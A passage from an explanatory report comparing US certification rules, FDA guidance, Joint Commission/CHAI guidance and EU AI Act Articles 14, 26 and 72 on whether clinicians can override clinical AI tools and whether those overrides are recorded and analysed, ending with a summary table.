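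Even for the alerts it covers, the rule concerns what the software can do. It does not require clinicians to give feedback or hospitals to analyse it, and the minimum export leaves out alerts that got no response.

HTI-1 required software to support descriptions of each predictive tool, called source attributes, including how and how often the tool's validity is monitored. Developers who supplied predictive tools also had to analyse and reduce the tools' risks. ONC's summary of its December 2025 deregulatory proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. The proposal would also drop the AI "model card" requirements.

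The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34. But Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule still removes all the source attributes and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. The feedback clause is separate from both, so it appears to survive. The federal certification criterion would then still require exporting feedback on simple rules, but would not require monitoring predictive models.

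The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's 2026 guidance explains how the agency interprets those conditions. The conditions imply that clinicians are free to disagree with the software, but they don't require anyone to count disagreements. In 2025 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real-world use. The request may lead to new guidance, but it creates no duties itself.

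The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, published joint guidance in 2025 that recommends ongoing quality monitoring of AI tools. The guidance is voluntary and sets no override threshold.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act goes further, though it doesn't mention an override rate either. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, expect many diagnostic and decision-support tools to count as "high-risk". Three articles of the Act matter most for these tools:

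- Article 14 requires providers, usually the developers, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system.
- Article 26 applies to deployers, such as hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs that it generates automatically.
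- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it goes on the market. Hospitals may supply some of that data.

A log can satisfy these rules but be of little use for studying overrides. The system might record each risk score and when it appeared, while the clinician's response is stored in the hospital's record software or not recorded at all. A hospital that wants to compare the two should arrange access to both before it signs a contract.

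The EU has postponed enforcement of the high-risk duties from August 2026, the date Dennstädt and colleagues give. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which should include most diagnostic software regulated as a medical device. The delay gives hospitals more time to prepare. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

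| Rule or guidance | Allowing overrides | Recording responses | Analysing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule | Not addressed in the feedback clause | Software must let users record and export feedback on evidence-based interventions | No duty on hospitals |
| FDA guidance on decision support (2026) | Clinicians must be able to review the basis for advice if the software is to avoid device regulation | No general duty | No general duty |
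| Joint Commission and CHAI (2025) | Voluntary guidance only | Voluntary guidance only | Recommends continuing monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required by design for high-risk systems | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals must give overseers enough authority | Hospitals must keep automatic logs, which may not include overrides | Hospitals must monitor the system, but need not calculate an override rate |
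| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Not addressed | Providers must collect performance data | Providers must analyse performance data |
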